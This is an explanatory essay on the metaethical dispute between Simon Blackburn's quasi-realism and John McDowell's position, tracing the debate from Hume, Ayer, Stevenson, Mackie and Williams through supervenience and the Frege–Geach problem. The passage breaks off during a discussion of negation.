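# Quasi-realism and the Objectivity of Moral Judgement: The Dispute between Simon Blackburn and John McDowell

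## Moral judgement and the scientific picture of the world before 1980

Quasi-realism is a position in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what people are doing when they make moral judgements and whether anything makes those judgements true. The British philosopher Simon Blackburn developed it from the 1970s on. He argues that moral judgements begin as attitudes of creatures with needs, but that people may still call them true, accuse one another of moral mistakes, and insist that cruelty would be wrong whatever anyone thought about it. John McDowell, a South African-born philosopher who taught at Oxford and then at Pittsburgh, objects that Blackburn starts from a picture of nature that already excludes value, and that no one has to define objectivity in the terms of natural science. Both men inherited the problem from an older argument that runs from David Hume in the eighteenth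 century to J. L. Mackie and Bernard Williams in the 1970s.

The judgement that it is wrong to kick dogs for fun is enough to raise the problem. A witness could describe the kick, the dog's yelp and bruise, and the kicker's laughter, and a vet could add what happened in the dog's nerves. Wrongness does not seem to be one more item in this description. Yet people treat the judgement much as they treat a statement of fact. They argue about it, they think that someone who denies it has made a mistake, and few would accept that the kicking would stop being wrong if everybody came to enjoy it.

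Philosophers express that last thought by calling a moral claim mind-independent, meaning that it would hold whatever anyone felt or thought about it. The wrongness of the kick does depend on the dog's pain, which is a mental state. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* (2007) points out that an action may be wrong only because of the pain it caused, or because of the agent's wicked intentions, without being mind-dependent in the relevant sense. That sense concerns whether the wrongness depends on the responses of those who judge.

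### Hume on projection

Hume used his image of projection for causes before he used it for morals. In *Of the idea of necessary connexion*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he asked where people get the idea that a cause must produce its effect. Someone who watches one billiard ball strike another sees that the balls touch and that the first moves before the second, but does not see that the second has to move. Watching a hundred such collisions changes nothing in the balls, but the observer comes to expect the second motion, by habit, on seeing the first, and feels the mind move from one to the other. Hume took this feeling to be the source of the idea of necessity. He thought people then attribute the necessity to the balls because the mind has "a great propensity to spread itself on external objects".

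Hume treated vice in a similar way in a later section of the *Treatise*, "Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason". He asked his reader to examine a wilful murder from every side. The reader would find passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but no further fact that is the vice, until he looked within himself and found a sentiment of disapproval.

Hume argued that reason alone cannot be the source of moral distinctions, because morality moves people to act and reason alone never does. Anyone who thinks, as Kant later did, that reason can move people by itself will reject the second premise. Hume also compared parricide with a sapling that outgrows and kills its parent oak. The relation of offspring to destroyed parent is the same in both cases, but nobody blames the sapling, so he concluded that the guilt cannot lie in the relation. He answered the objection that a tree has no will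 by saying that the murderer's will is only a different cause of the same relation. This answer is less convincing, since intending someone's death seems to be itself a relation to that person, which no sapling has to its parent.

The best-known statement of the picture comes from "Concerning Moral Sentiment", an appendix to Hume's *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). Hume held that reason discovers objects as they stand in nature, while taste gilds and stains them with colours borrowed from sentiment and so "raises, in a manner, a new creation". Euclid explained every quality of the circle but never mentioned its beauty, because, Hume thought, the beauty is an effect that the figure has on a certain kind of mind. Moral judgement still depends on reason, which must establish all the facts before sentiment responds. Nobody can judge a killing, for example, before knowing whether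 the dead man was the aggressor.

The metaphors of gilding and staining suggest a coat of paint that hides what is really there, while the metaphor of a new creation suggests that something now exists which did not exist before. The essay *The Nature of Morals Founded on the Human Fabric* examines how Hume could reconcile the "new creation" with his insistence that moral distinctions are real, and whether the verdicts of taste can be true or false. Hume compared virtue and vice to colours and sounds, which the science of his day located in the perceiver rather than in objects, and he added that this discovery made little or no difference to practice.

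### Ayer and Stevenson on moral language

In the *Treatise* Hume wrote that a person who calls an action vicious means only that he has a feeling of blame on contemplating it. Taken literally, this makes a moral judgement a report about the speaker. If Ann calls dog-kicking wrong and Bob denies it, Ann is reporting her disapproval and Bob his lack of it. Both reports may be true, so on this reading Ann and Bob do not disagree.

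A. J. Ayer avoided this result in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) by separating reports of feeling from expressions of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* illustrates the difference by noting that one can express dislike by stating that one dislikes something, or by booing, which is neither true nor false. In Ayer's example, a person who calls stealing money wrong does much the same as someone who exclaims "Stealing money!!" in a tone of special disapproval. Ayer's reason for this account came from outside ethics. He was a logical positivist, and held that a sentence states something only if it is true by definition or if observation could count for or against it. He thought moral sentences met neither condition, so he needed another account of what they do. He accepted the consequence that people never really argue about values. They argue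 about the facts of the case, and if they agree on those and still feel differently, they have nothing left to argue about.

The American philosopher C. L. Stevenson thought this account left too much out. In a 1937 paper and then in *Ethics and Language* (1944), he distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Ann and Bob may share every belief about dogs and still disagree, because she wants the kicking to stop and he does not. Stevenson added that people use moral words to influence others as well as to vent feeling. His first rough model for "this is wrong" was "I disapprove of this; do so as well".

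Stevenson's emphasis on influence made it hard for him to account for reasons. He allowed any factual statement to count as a reason for a moral judgement if the speaker thinks it likely to change the hearer's attitude, so the link between reason and judgement is psychological, not logical. Suppose Ann tells Bob either that dogs feel pain much as he does or that a neighbour he despises also kicks dogs. Either remark might stop Bob kicking dogs by giving him a new belief, but only the first bears on whether kicking dogs is wrong. Stevenson did separate "rational" methods, which change attitudes by way of beliefs, from "persuasive" ones such as tone of voice and metaphor, but both of Ann's remarks count as rational. Alasdair MacIntyre made the general complaint in *After Virtue* (1981), where he argued that emotivism, the name for this family of theories, erases any real distinction between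 manipulating people and treating them as able to weigh reasons. Stevenson could reply that calling one remark relevant and the other a mere trick is a further value judgement, which he can analyse like any other. This reply is consistent, but it leaves open what would make that further judgement better than its opposite.

### Mackie's argument from queerness

Mackie, an Australian who taught at Oxford, agreed that the world contains no objective values, but he thought that most people who make moral judgements assume that it does. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), he found this assumption in its purest form in Plato, who held that the Good is part of the fabric of the world and that anyone who knows it is moved to pursue it. Mackie called a value of this kind "objectively prescriptive" because it is there to be discovered and determines what people should do, whatever they want.

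R. M. Hare, another Oxford philosopher, had doubted whether it meant anything to ask if values were objective. He imagined two worlds, one with objective values built into it and one in which they had been annihilated, where people went on caring about the same things, and asked what the difference would be. Mackie answered that in the first world something backs up what people care about. People could also come to care in different ways. In the first world a child could learn not to kick dogs by finding something out, whereas in the second the child could only develop a new feeling. Mackie also distinguished objectivity from agreement. If every human being condemned dog-kicking, the value would be shared, or "intersubjective", but it might still not be objective.

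Mackie gave two main arguments against objective values. The first starts from the variety of moral codes, which he thought easier to explain by people's attachment to their own ways of life than by faulty perception of objective values. The second, the argument from queerness, is that objective values would be unlike anything else known to exist, since a mere fact would have a demand built into it. People would also need a special faculty to detect them, because neither the senses nor ordinary inference seems able to. Mackie's example is an act of cruelty, such as causing pain just for fun, which is wrong because it is cruel. The wrongness does not follow logically from the natural facts, yet it is no coincidence either, and Mackie asked what in the world that "because" could stand for. He thought it simpler to suppose that people notice the cruelty and respond to it with disapproval.

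The oddity of the things matters more than the oddity of knowing them, since people need a special faculty only if the qualities to be detected are special. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Anti-Realism* reaches the same verdict about which strand of the argument bears the load. Berker (2019), in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, sets out in steps the reasoning that most readers find in Mackie. Fitted to the dog, it runs:

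1. Anyone who judges that kicking dogs for fun is wrong claims that the act has an objectively prescriptive quality.
2. Nothing in the world has such a quality.
3. So the judgement is false.

Mackie still had to explain why so many people make the same mistake. As Joyce notes in *Patterns of objectification*, he borrowed Hume's image of the mind spreading itself on external objects and held that people read their feelings into the things that arouse them.

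Berker thinks this standard reading gets Mackie wrong. By his count, Mackie denies the existence of "objective values" forty-six times and never denies that there are moral values. When Mackie defines an error theory, he says that the claim to objectivity that accompanies moral judgements is false, not the judgements themselves. The second half of the book also defends a moral theory, which would make little sense if Mackie had already shown that nothing is right or wrong. On Berker's reading, Mackie could say that kicking dogs is wrong by standards people have made, and that their only error is to think they discovered those standards. The textual case is strong, but "error theory" has come to refer to the harsher view that moral judgements themselves are false.

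### Four positions on one judgement

The main positions differ in what their defenders say about the dog.

| Position | "Kicking dogs for fun is wrong" |
|---|---|
| Moral realism | The sentence describes a moral fact, and is true. The fact does not depend on anyone's attitude to the kicking. |
| Error theory | The sentence claims to describe an objective value. There are none, so it is false. |
| Expressivism | The disapproval that speakers express with the sentence explains its meaning. No fact that it describes does so. |
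| Projectivism | The world contains the kick, the pain and the fun, but no wrongness. People's attitude to those things explains why the act seems to have a further quality. |

Expressivism is a thesis about meaning, and projectivism is a thesis about why the world seems to contain values, so one person can hold both. A projectivist can also be an error theorist, as Mackie was on the standard reading. Blackburn later combined projectivism with expressivism and denied that ordinary moral judgement involves any error. Some philosophers also use "realism" in a weaker sense, for the view that moral judgements can be true and that some of them are, without requiring independence from attitudes.

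### Williams's absolute conception

The second step of the queerness argument relies on some prior view of what the world contains, since a quality is odd only by comparison with things that are not. Lillehammer's *The Argument from Queerness* takes Mackie to be offering several arguments under one name, each meant to show that some supposed feature of objective value has no place in a scientific or otherwise naturalistic worldview. Glenn Peoples, who writes on philosophy and theology, says the argument needs the assumption that an unintended physical universe is all there is.

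Bernard Williams gave the most careful account of what a description of the world that does not depend on any particular perspective, human or other, might be. In *Descartes: The Project of Pure Enquiry* (1978), he began from the thought that knowledge is of something that is there whether or not anybody knows it. Suppose that an observer with normal colour vision and one who is colour-blind have different pictures of the same thing. If both have knowledge, a wider account should show how each picture arises from the one reality. That account may have its own limits of viewpoint and need a wider one in turn. The series ends with the perspective-independent description, which Williams called the absolute conception. It would not include the green of grass, but it would include wavelengths, eyes and brains, and with them an explanation of why human beings see grass as green.

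Williams saw a difficulty in his own conception. It is empty if it means only "whatever all these pictures are pictures of", but any fuller version looks like one more human picture. He thought physical science offered a solution, because investigators quite unlike human beings might arrive at it, and because it could help explain how creatures come to have their various pictures, including science itself.

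In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams contrasted science with ethics. Scientists can coherently hope to converge on an answer because it describes how things are. People might converge on ethical answers too, but Williams did not think the best explanation would be of the same kind. If the whole world came to condemn dog-kicking, one would explain this by sympathy, upbringing and the needs of social life. Williams still allowed for ethical knowledge. People who share a concept such as cruelty can apply it correctly or incorrectly, and he accepted that they may know that an act is cruel.

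The picture also has a history outside philosophy. In his lecture *Science as a Vocation* (1917), the German sociologist Max Weber described the world as disenchanted, meaning that modern people no longer appeal to mysterious powers and believe they could in principle master everything by calculation. In such a world, people can learn from science how to get what they want but not what is worth wanting. McDowell later accused Blackburn of treating this disenchanted nature as the whole of nature.

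What Williams's conception encourages, then, is a blunter thought than any he committed himself to. As a premise it reads:

> A feature of the world is objective only if it would appear in a complete scientific description that does not depend on any creature's particular point of view.

Such a description of the kick would include nerve signals, the kicker's pleasure and the onlookers' disapproval, but no wrongness. If only what belongs in such a description is objective, the wrongness is not objective. This argument is valid, and much of its appeal comes from the prestige of the sciences. But no experiment supports its premise about objectivity, which is a philosophical claim about what deserves the name "objective". The premise also applies beyond morals, since anyone who accepts it has to deny that grass is objectively green. Hume had welcomed that result, but McDowell, who rejected the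 absolute conception as a measure of what is real, would count it against the premise.

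## Blackburn on how creatures with needs come to value things, from 1971

Blackburn agreed with Hume that people project their sentiments onto a world that contains no values. He added an account of why creatures in such a world would have moral sentiments, starting from their needs. People need food, shelter and safety, and almost everyone depends on others to get them. Hume illustrated the resulting problem in the *Treatise* with two farmers, one whose corn is ripe today and one whose corn will be ripe tomorrow. Both would do well if they harvested one field together and then the other. But once the first farmer's corn is in, he no longer needs help. If his neighbour foresees this, they will both work alone and lose their harvests.

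A promise solves the problem only if the farmers care about keeping promises. In *An Ethical Dialogue* (2023), a short conversation between a realist, an expressivist and a quasi-realist, Blackburn traces moral sentiments to this kind of need. These sentiments make trust possible by leading people to care about cooperating and being trustworthy, so others can safely help a farmer who would be ashamed to stay at home.

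On this account, each farmer starts with a preference about what the other will do, then presses it on the other with thanks, complaints and refusals to help again. Because what people do depends on what they care about, the farmers also come to approve of neighbours who care about promises and to disapprove of those who do not, and no step in this account requires them to detect a moral fact.

### From dislike to demand

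Blackburn's book *Ruling Passions* (1998) places ethics among the other concerns of human nature, and describes a staircase of attitudes that runs from mere dislike to the demand that everyone share one's disapproval. Suppose that Ann spends Monday bringing in Bob's corn because he has promised to bring in hers on Tuesday, and that on Tuesday he stays at home. The attitudes could then build up as follows:

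1. Ann dislikes having to work alone, much as she would dislike rain.
2. She is angry with Bob for breaking his promise, and would be angry with anyone who did the same.
3. Their neighbour Carol reacts to Ann's anger. She might have told Ann that the quarrel was a private matter, but she shares the anger instead.
4. Carol encourages the rest of the village to be angry too, and so treats the broken promise as a matter of public concern.
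5. She turns against Dan, who knows what happened and does not care.
6. She also turns against Eve, who is angry with Bob but puts up with Dan's indifference.

Blackburn draws no sharp line where morality begins, though Carol is clearly close to it once she starts recruiting the village. In *Social and individual expression* he considers emotions, prescriptions and desires as possible starting points for a theory like his, but says he prefers the less specific word "attitude". The example suggests why, since Carol's disapproval includes a feeling, a readiness to act and a demand on other people, and none of these would be enough alone.

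In *Moral Attitudes for Non-Cognitivists*, Björnsson and McPherson explain why such a theory has to specify which attitudes are moral. A sports fan who boos her team for playing badly does not disagree with someone who thinks the team morally blameless. So if moral disagreement is a clash of attitudes, only some clashes can count. The staircase classes the fan's attitude as non-moral, provided she does not mind whether anyone else boos. It helps less with someone who despises everyone who likes ugly buildings and everyone who tolerates those people. This person is as insistent as Carol, but the attitude still seems to be a matter of taste.

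The American philosopher Allan Gibbard tied moral disapproval to guilt and resentment. In reply, Björnsson and McPherson imagine a society that uses the word "wrong" for much the same acts and purposes as English speakers do, but links it to shame and contempt. It would be odd to say that these people had no view about whether breaking promises is wrong. Björnsson and McPherson conclude that people who disagree morally need not share one type of attitude, and they look for what is distinctive about moral judgements in their function. Blackburn can accept this more easily than Gibbard can, since his genealogy already starts from what the attitudes do for those who have them.

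### Sensibilities as devices

For Blackburn, a sensibility is a disposition to respond to certain features of a situation with certain attitudes. He compares a person who has one to a device with an input and an output. Carol's input is that Bob made a promise, that Ann relied on it and that Bob stayed at home out of laziness. Her output is anger and pressure on others to be angry. If she learned that Bob had been in bed with a fever, both input and output would change. Dan takes in the same facts but does not get angry. Another villager might be angry only when the victim is a relative.

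People have good reason to compare these devices, because they have to live with the outputs. They can complain that someone's sensibility ignores a feature it should respond to, such as Bob's fever, or that its outputs do not fit together. Blackburn says that a politician who thinks he must not lie but sees nothing wrong in breaking promises has a fracture in his attitudes. People can also point to what life is like among those who share a given sensibility. But each of these complaints is the output of somebody's sensibility. When Carol condemns Dan's indifference she relies on her own standards, and if she comes to doubt one of those she can examine it only by relying on others. Blackburn borrows an image from the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath, who wrote of sailors repairing their boat plank by plank at sea, with no dock to put into.

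Blackburn thinks that separating input (the features that prompt a reaction) from output (the reaction itself) also makes criticism easier, because someone can first list the features and then ask whether the reaction is a good way to respond to them. Sensibility theorists, including McDowell, hold that the features and the reaction cannot always be separated. Ross and Turner (2005) report in *Sensibility Theory and Conservative Complacency* that Blackburn argued this theory encourages people to be complacent about the reactions they already have, a charge Ross and Turner dispute.

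The genealogy explains why people who depend on one another would come to disapprove of breaking promises, but it does not show that breaking promises is wrong. A village can also gain from hating outsiders, and similar pressures could turn that hatred from a dislike into a demand on everyone. Blackburn does not claim that the genealogy justifies our values. In his view, whether Bob acted wrongly is a moral question, and we answer it by talking about Ann's corn and her reliance on him. According to the University of Cambridge's description of *Ruling Passions*, he offers a naturalistic ethics that does not debunk the ethical by reducing it to the non-ethical.

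The genealogy also doesn't refute moral realism. People presumably evolved the ability to count because it was useful, and nobody infers from this that there is no fact about how many sheep are in a field. A realist could accept everything Blackburn says about trust and add that the farmers gradually became able to recognise what was wrong all along. Blackburn therefore needs further reasons for leaving moral facts out of the explanation. In *Spreading the Word* (1984) he gave three, concerning economy, motivation and a relation philosophers call supervenience.

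### Economy and motivation

Blackburn's account mentions only the natural world and people's reactions to it, so it assumes less than a realist's. In the dialogue, Blackburn's realist holds that people feel the proper horror at the concentration camps only once they are satisfied that what happened there was wrong. The quasi-realist answers that this adds an unnecessary step. He and the expressivist take in the horrors and respond with revulsion, whereas the realist takes in the same horrors, consults a separate world of duties and prohibitions, and only then feels revulsion. The realist is right about some cases, since Carol might need to think before she blamed Bob. But she would be thinking about the promise, the fever and the corn, and it is not obvious that she would also have to find a further property.

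This argument works best against realists who believe in such a further property. Other realists hold that moral properties are natural ones, so that goodness, for example, might just be the creation of happiness. They posit no properties that Blackburn does not already recognise. The realist in the dialogue mentions their view near the beginning and rejects it, and the dialogue does not return to it.

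The link with motivation goes back to Hume's claim that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Björnsson and McPherson explain the modern version with an example from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A shopper carries a grocery list, while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his cart. If the detective's list does not match the cart, the list is wrong. If the shopper's list does not match, he has to change what is in the cart. Beliefs are like the detective's list, and desires are like the shopper's. Someone who sincerely judges that she ought to keep a promise usually feels some pull towards keeping it, which is easy to understand if the judgement is, or includes, an attitude like a desire.

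Some people, however, seem to make moral judgements without being moved. A depressed man may know that he ought to visit his mother and feel nothing. Björnsson and McPherson suggest two replies. The depression may hide the man's disposition to be moved without removing it, or his judgement may count as moral because he belongs to a community whose members are normally moved by such judgements. They also imagine a community that has only ever classified acts as "wrong" out of curiosity. It is much less clear that its members think the acts are wrong. This supports a link between moral language and motivation in a community as a whole. Such a link is weaker than one in every individual, but it may be all that Blackburn needs.

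### The ban on mixed worlds

Blackburn's third reason starts from a principle that almost everyone accepts, that there can be no moral difference without a natural one. Philosophers express this by saying that the moral *supervenes* on the natural. Suppose a second farmer breaks a promise to a second neighbour, and the two cases are exactly alike in what the farmers said, why they stayed at home, how the neighbours were affected and every other natural respect. It seems impossible that Bob acted wrongly and the second farmer did not.

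Blackburn first argued in 1971 that realists cannot explain this, and he restated the argument in *Spreading the Word* and in a 1985 paper. In the version below, N is a complete natural description of an act and M is a moral property such as wrongness. □ means "it is conceptually necessary that", so anyone who denies the statement after it has misunderstood the concepts involved.

- **Supervenience:** □(if some act is N and M, then every act that is N is M)
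- **No entailment:** not □(every act that is N is M)

According to the second premise, no natural description settles a moral question by meaning alone. Utilitarians think that Bob may break his promise if this produces the most happiness, and followers of Kant think he may not. One side is mistaken, but neither has misunderstood the word "wrong". So there are conceptually possible worlds where breaking a promise in such a case is always wrong and others where it never is, and the supervenience premise excludes any other kind.

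| World | Acts that are N | Do the concepts allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| N goes with M | All are wrong | Yes |
| N goes without M | None is wrong | Yes |
| Mixed | Some are wrong and some are not | No |

Blackburn asked why the mixed world should be impossible. If wrongness is a real property, and nothing in the concept ties it to N, then it should be possible for one N act to be wrong and another not. In 1984 he compared the realist's position to having two groups of people with "a ban on them travelling to the same place" and no explanation of the ban.

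He thought he could explain it himself. Moral attitudes are there to guide decisions, and if Carol condemned one broken promise and excused another exactly like it, her attitudes would guide nobody. So the practice of moral judgement requires people to treat like cases alike. The concepts allow both unmixed worlds because the practice doesn't require everyone to have the same sensibility.

Sydney Shoemaker objected in 1987 that Blackburn "is trying to explain a non-fact". Shoemaker thought that moral truths could be necessary in the same way that every atom of gold must have 79 protons, though nobody could learn this from the meaning of the word "gold". On this view, if Bob's act is wrong, then an exactly similar act is wrong in every possible world, so one of the two unmixed worlds is impossible. The mixed world is impossible for the same reason, so there is no special ban on mixed worlds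 to explain.

This is probably the most common reply to Blackburn, but it answers a different question. He wants to know why a competent speaker can rule out the mixed world without knowing which moral theory is true. Noonan (2020), in *Blackburn's Supervenience Argument Against Moral Realism*, points out that the 1971 version of the argument did not mention possible worlds, and thinks that Shoemaker's objection does not affect it. Mitchell's *Mixed Up about Mixed Worlds* (2017), which Blackburn calls an immaculate account of the argument, also says that many critics have missed its point. But Mitchell thinks that the argument needs support that Blackburn did not clearly provide, and that it raises problems for theories other than realism too.

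### Whether a realist can explain the ban

Noonan then offers realists an explanation. Suppose that English speakers introduce the name "Julius" for whoever invented the zip. The inventor was Whitcomb L. Judson, but nobody can work this out from the name, so nobody can tell by reflection alone that a friend of Judson's is a friend of Julius's. Yet anyone who understands the name can tell that if two people have exactly the same friends, then either both are friends of Julius or neither is. Blackburn found the same pattern in morals. If "wrongness" names whichever natural property fits a certain description, then two acts with all the same natural properties must both be wrong or both not be wrong, although nobody can tell from the word's meaning which property it names.

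Noonan's explanation works only for realists who think that wrongness is a natural property and that this is part of what the word means. It doesn't help followers of G. E. Moore, who held that goodness is a property of its own kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* describes a reply they could make, that people just happen to have adopted concepts with the ban built in. Blackburn would then ask why people adopted those concepts. He has an answer, but the Mooreans so far do not. Hattiangadi (2018), in *Moral Supervenience*, advises them to reject supervenience itself. This removes the need for an explanation, but they would have to accept that two broken promises could be alike in every natural respect and only one of them be wrong.

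Nicholas Sturgeon (2009) doubted that there is any one principle of supervenience that all sides must accept. If the moral supervenes on the *natural*, then two worlds that differ only in what their gods are doing cannot differ morally, and a religious believer may deny this. If it supervenes on the *non-moral*, the principle rules out some philosophers' view that goodness is the same property as pleasantness. On that view, two worlds could differ only in how much pleasure they contain, which would be a moral difference without a non-moral one. If it supervenes on *all* properties, the principle is trivial, because moral properties are among them. Ridge (2007), in *Anti reductionism and supervenience*, replied to Sturgeon's argument before it appeared in print. He concedes much of it, but thinks it supports a version that nobody has to reject, on which the moral supervenes on whatever is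 either non-moral or descriptive. Pleasantness is descriptive even if it is also goodness, so hedonists can accept this version.

Sturgeon and Nick Zangwill also questioned Blackburn's explanation of the ban. Consistent attitudes are useful, since Carol's neighbours cannot learn what she demands of them unless her anger follows features they can recognise. But this gives her a reason to be consistent only about the cases villagers are likely to meet. The principle of supervenience covers every conceivable case, including ones that no creature will ever have to decide about, and it is supposed to be true because of what moral words mean. Usefulness does not obviously explain either feature of the principle. So the argument is a serious problem for Moorean realists but only a minor one for naturalistic realists, and Blackburn has an advantage over the Mooreans because he has part of an explanation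 and they have none.

### Brighouse's objection

Blackburn denied that ordinary moral thought contains the mistake Mackie found in it. Brighouse (1990), in *Blackburn's Projectivism*, examined how Blackburn used moral language to support this denial. In *Spreading the Word*, Blackburn had imagined a language that replaces "good" and "bad" with the signs H! and B!, which stand roughly for "hooray" and "boo". "Lying is wrong" becomes B!(lying). "If lying is wrong, then teaching people to lie is wrong" becomes an endorsement of a pattern of attitudes in which those who disapprove of lying also disapprove of teaching it. Blackburn suggested that English speakers use words that look like descriptions because it is convenient.

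Brighouse's counterexample is "If Mrs Thatcher is evil then she will win the next election", which joins a moral claim to a plain prediction. On Blackburn's theory the whole sentence cannot simply be true or false, because its first half expresses an attitude. But it does not seem to endorse a pattern of attitudes either, since winning an election is not an attitude. Brighouse admits he has not shown that a translation is impossible. He argues that Blackburn needs a systematic way of translating such sentences, because a translation invented for one case would not explain how people ordinarily think.

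Blackburn can reply that people need to keep their beliefs in order as well as their attitudes. His quasi-realist treats conditionals as a way of exploring whether a whole set of attitudes and beliefs is defensible. Someone who trusts Bob's conscience might say, "If it was wrong to stay at home, Bob will apologise." She is prepared to expect an apology if she comes to disapprove of what he did. But her disapproval is not evidence about what Bob will do. It bears on the prediction only because she assumes that Bob's conscience will agree with hers, and Blackburn has to describe this assumption without treating wrongness as something they both detect.

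Even if he cannot, his account of how we come to value things may still be correct, since projectivism is not a thesis about meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectivism and Quasi-realism* gives the example of Jane, who sees two youths hurting a cat, feels disapproval, and projects the feeling onto what she sees. She might thereby form a genuine belief that the act has the property of being impermissible. Blackburn would then be wrong about what her judgement meant, even though he had correctly explained its origin.

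## How quasi-realism argues for moral logic, truth and mind-independence

If Jane's judgement about the cat is a belief that the act has a property no act really has, it is false, and Blackburn is left with the error theory he set out to avoid. So besides explaining where moral judgements come from, he has to show that Jane's judgement expresses an attitude, and that she may still reason from it, call it true, and say that hurting the cat would be wrong whatever she felt. Blackburn describes this as earning the right to speak as realists do. Reasoning is the hardest part for him, because moral sentences often occur inside longer sentences, where nobody is using them to express an attitude.

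### The Frege–Geach problem

Peter Geach, a British logician, set out the difficulty in 1965 with an argument about tormenting a cat. Blackburn's version is about lying:

1. If lying is wrong, getting your little brother to lie is wrong.
2. Lying is wrong.
3. So getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

The conclusion plainly follows. But someone who sees nothing wrong with lying can accept the first premise, so the words "lying is wrong" do not express disapproval there. If they only express disapproval in the second premise, their meaning changes between the premises. The argument would then commit the same fallacy as this one: if Ann is at the bank, her feet are wet; Ann is at the bank, paying in a cheque; so her feet are wet. Geach took the principle that a thought can have the same content whether or not anyone asserts it from the German logician Gottlob Frege. Realists can apply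 this principle easily because they think "lying is wrong" describes the same supposed fact in both premises, but Blackburn has to find something else that stays the same.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an adequate account should derive the meaning of a complex sentence from the meanings of its parts and preserve the logical relations between moral judgements. It should also not imply that people have attitudes they lack. For example, someone who says "I wonder whether lying is wrong" has usually not decided to disapprove of lying.

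Descriptions do not seem to be the only sentences that can stand in logical relations. Hare pointed out in 1952 that "If it is raining, take an umbrella" and "It is raining" support the command "Take an umbrella", much as the corresponding statements support a prediction. But he did not show how to construct such a logic for moral language. Schroeder (2011), in *Higher-Order Attitudes, Frege's Abyss, and the Truth in Propositions*, credits Blackburn with the first clear picture of how an expressivist might do so.

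### Attitudes towards attitudes

The language of H! and B! that Brighouse examined has two further signs. Vertical bars turn the expression of an attitude into a name for it, so B!(lying) expresses disapproval of lying, while |B!(lying)| refers to that disapproval. A semicolon between two such names means that the one attitude brings the other with it. In this notation the first premise becomes:

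H!(|B!(lying)| ; |B!(getting your little brother to lie)|)

A person can endorse this pattern of attitudes without disapproving of lying, which explains how someone who sees nothing wrong with lying can accept the premise.

Suppose that Carol accepts both premises but doesn't disapprove of getting the boy to lie. She approves of sensibilities that join the two disapprovals, yet she has one without the other. Blackburn said that such a person has a "fractured sensibility", of which nobody could approve, because such conflicting attitudes cannot guide choices.

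As Schroeder notes, approving of one combination of attitudes does not stop Carol from also approving of its opposite. She might be all for disapproving of both acts, and equally happy for people to disapprove of lying alone. He therefore prefers a negative version of the theory, on which the conditional expresses disapproval of a combination:

BOO(disapproving of lying & not disapproving of getting your little brother to lie)

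Carol then disapproves of the very state of mind she is in.

The British philosopher Bob Hale and the American G. F. Schueler objected that this account misidentifies Carol's mistake. On Blackburn's theory, to disapprove of something in this way is to think it wrong, so Carol merely has a combination of attitudes that she thinks it wrong to have. Similarly, a man who thinks jealousy is wrong but is jealous anyway fails by his own moral standards. He has not contradicted himself, whereas someone who accepts the two premises and denies the conclusion has.

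Blackburn might have replied that contradiction is just one variety of this kind of disorder. Mark van Roojen's version of the objection, published in 1996, makes that reply harder to sustain. Suppose a tyrant threatens to kill hostages unless everyone who disapproves of lying also disapproves of whistling. Someone might then argue:

1. It is wrong to disapprove of lying without disapproving of whistling.
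2. Lying is wrong.
3. So whistling is wrong.

Both premises could be true, but the conclusion does not follow. Yet on the negative version of the theory, the first premise expresses the same attitude as "If lying is wrong, whistling is wrong", from which the conclusion does follow. So the theory counts bad arguments as valid, even if it describes the right kind of clash. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies* gives a related example, "Laughing is wrong, but I don't believe that it is." This is very odd to say, but most philosophers think it could be true. If a clash of attitudes were enough for logical inconsistency, it would be a contradiction.

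### Commitments and trees

In "Attitudes and Contents" (1988), Blackburn changed his account and explained a conditional by what a person commits herself to when she accepts it. She is, in his phrase, "tied to a tree", which for the first premise has two branches. She must either deny that lying is wrong or accept that getting the boy to lie is wrong, and if she closes one branch she must take the other. Logicians use similar trees to test arguments, drawing a branch for each way a set of sentences could be true and closing any branch that contains a contradiction. Carol closes the first branch when she accepts that lying is wrong. If she also rejects the conclusion, she closes the second and cannot meet all her commitments.

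This account explains Carol's error better than calling it a moral fault does, because she fails by a standard that applies to anyone who tries to keep several commitments at once, whatever their moral views. It also helps with the mixed sentences that Brighouse used against Blackburn. Someone who accepts "If it was wrong to stay at home, Bob will apologise" is committed to either rejecting the moral judgement or expecting Bob to apologise, and a person can be committed to this choice as easily as to one between two moral judgements.

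Schroeder thinks van Roojen's objection still applies. English could have had a predicate that expresses the state of being tied between two thoughts, and a simple sentence containing it would then have the logical powers of a conditional. No familiar predicate seems to work like that. Blackburn also needed different accounts of "not" for different kinds of sentence, and he allowed at the end of the paper that the word might not mean exactly the same thing in moral and non-moral sentences. He claimed only that its logical role is similar enough for people to use ordinary logic in both.

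Wright (1989), in *Misunderstandings Made Manifest*, raised a problem that would remain even if Blackburn could translate every moral sentence into an expression of attitude and preserve all the logical relations. This could show that moral sentences are really expressions of attitude, but it could equally show that the supposed expressions are really assertions. To choose between these, Blackburn needs an independent account of genuine assertion, and anyone who had one could apply it directly to moral sentences without the translation. Blackburn can accept this if he claims less for the translation. His reasons for thinking that moral judgements express attitudes concern economy, motivation and supervenience, and the translation only has to show that moral logic gives no reason to think otherwise.

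### Three places for "not"

Unwin (1999), in *Quasi-Realism, Negation, and the Frege-Geach Problem*, argued that expressivists have trouble explaining "not", a simpler word than "if". The sentence "Jon thinks murder is wrong" has three places for a "not", but the expressivist's version has only two.

| What Jon thinks | The expressivist's version |
|---|---|
| Jon thinks murder is wrong | Jon disapproves of murder |
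| Jon does *not* think murder is wrong | Jon does not disapprove of murder |
| Jon thinks *not* murdering is wrong | Jon disapproves of not murdering |
| Jon thinks murder is *not* wrong | ? |

If Jon has never considered whether murder is wrong, he does not think it is wrong. If he believes in a duty to murder, he thinks not murdering is wrong. The blank row is for the case where Jon has thought about murder and finds it acceptable.

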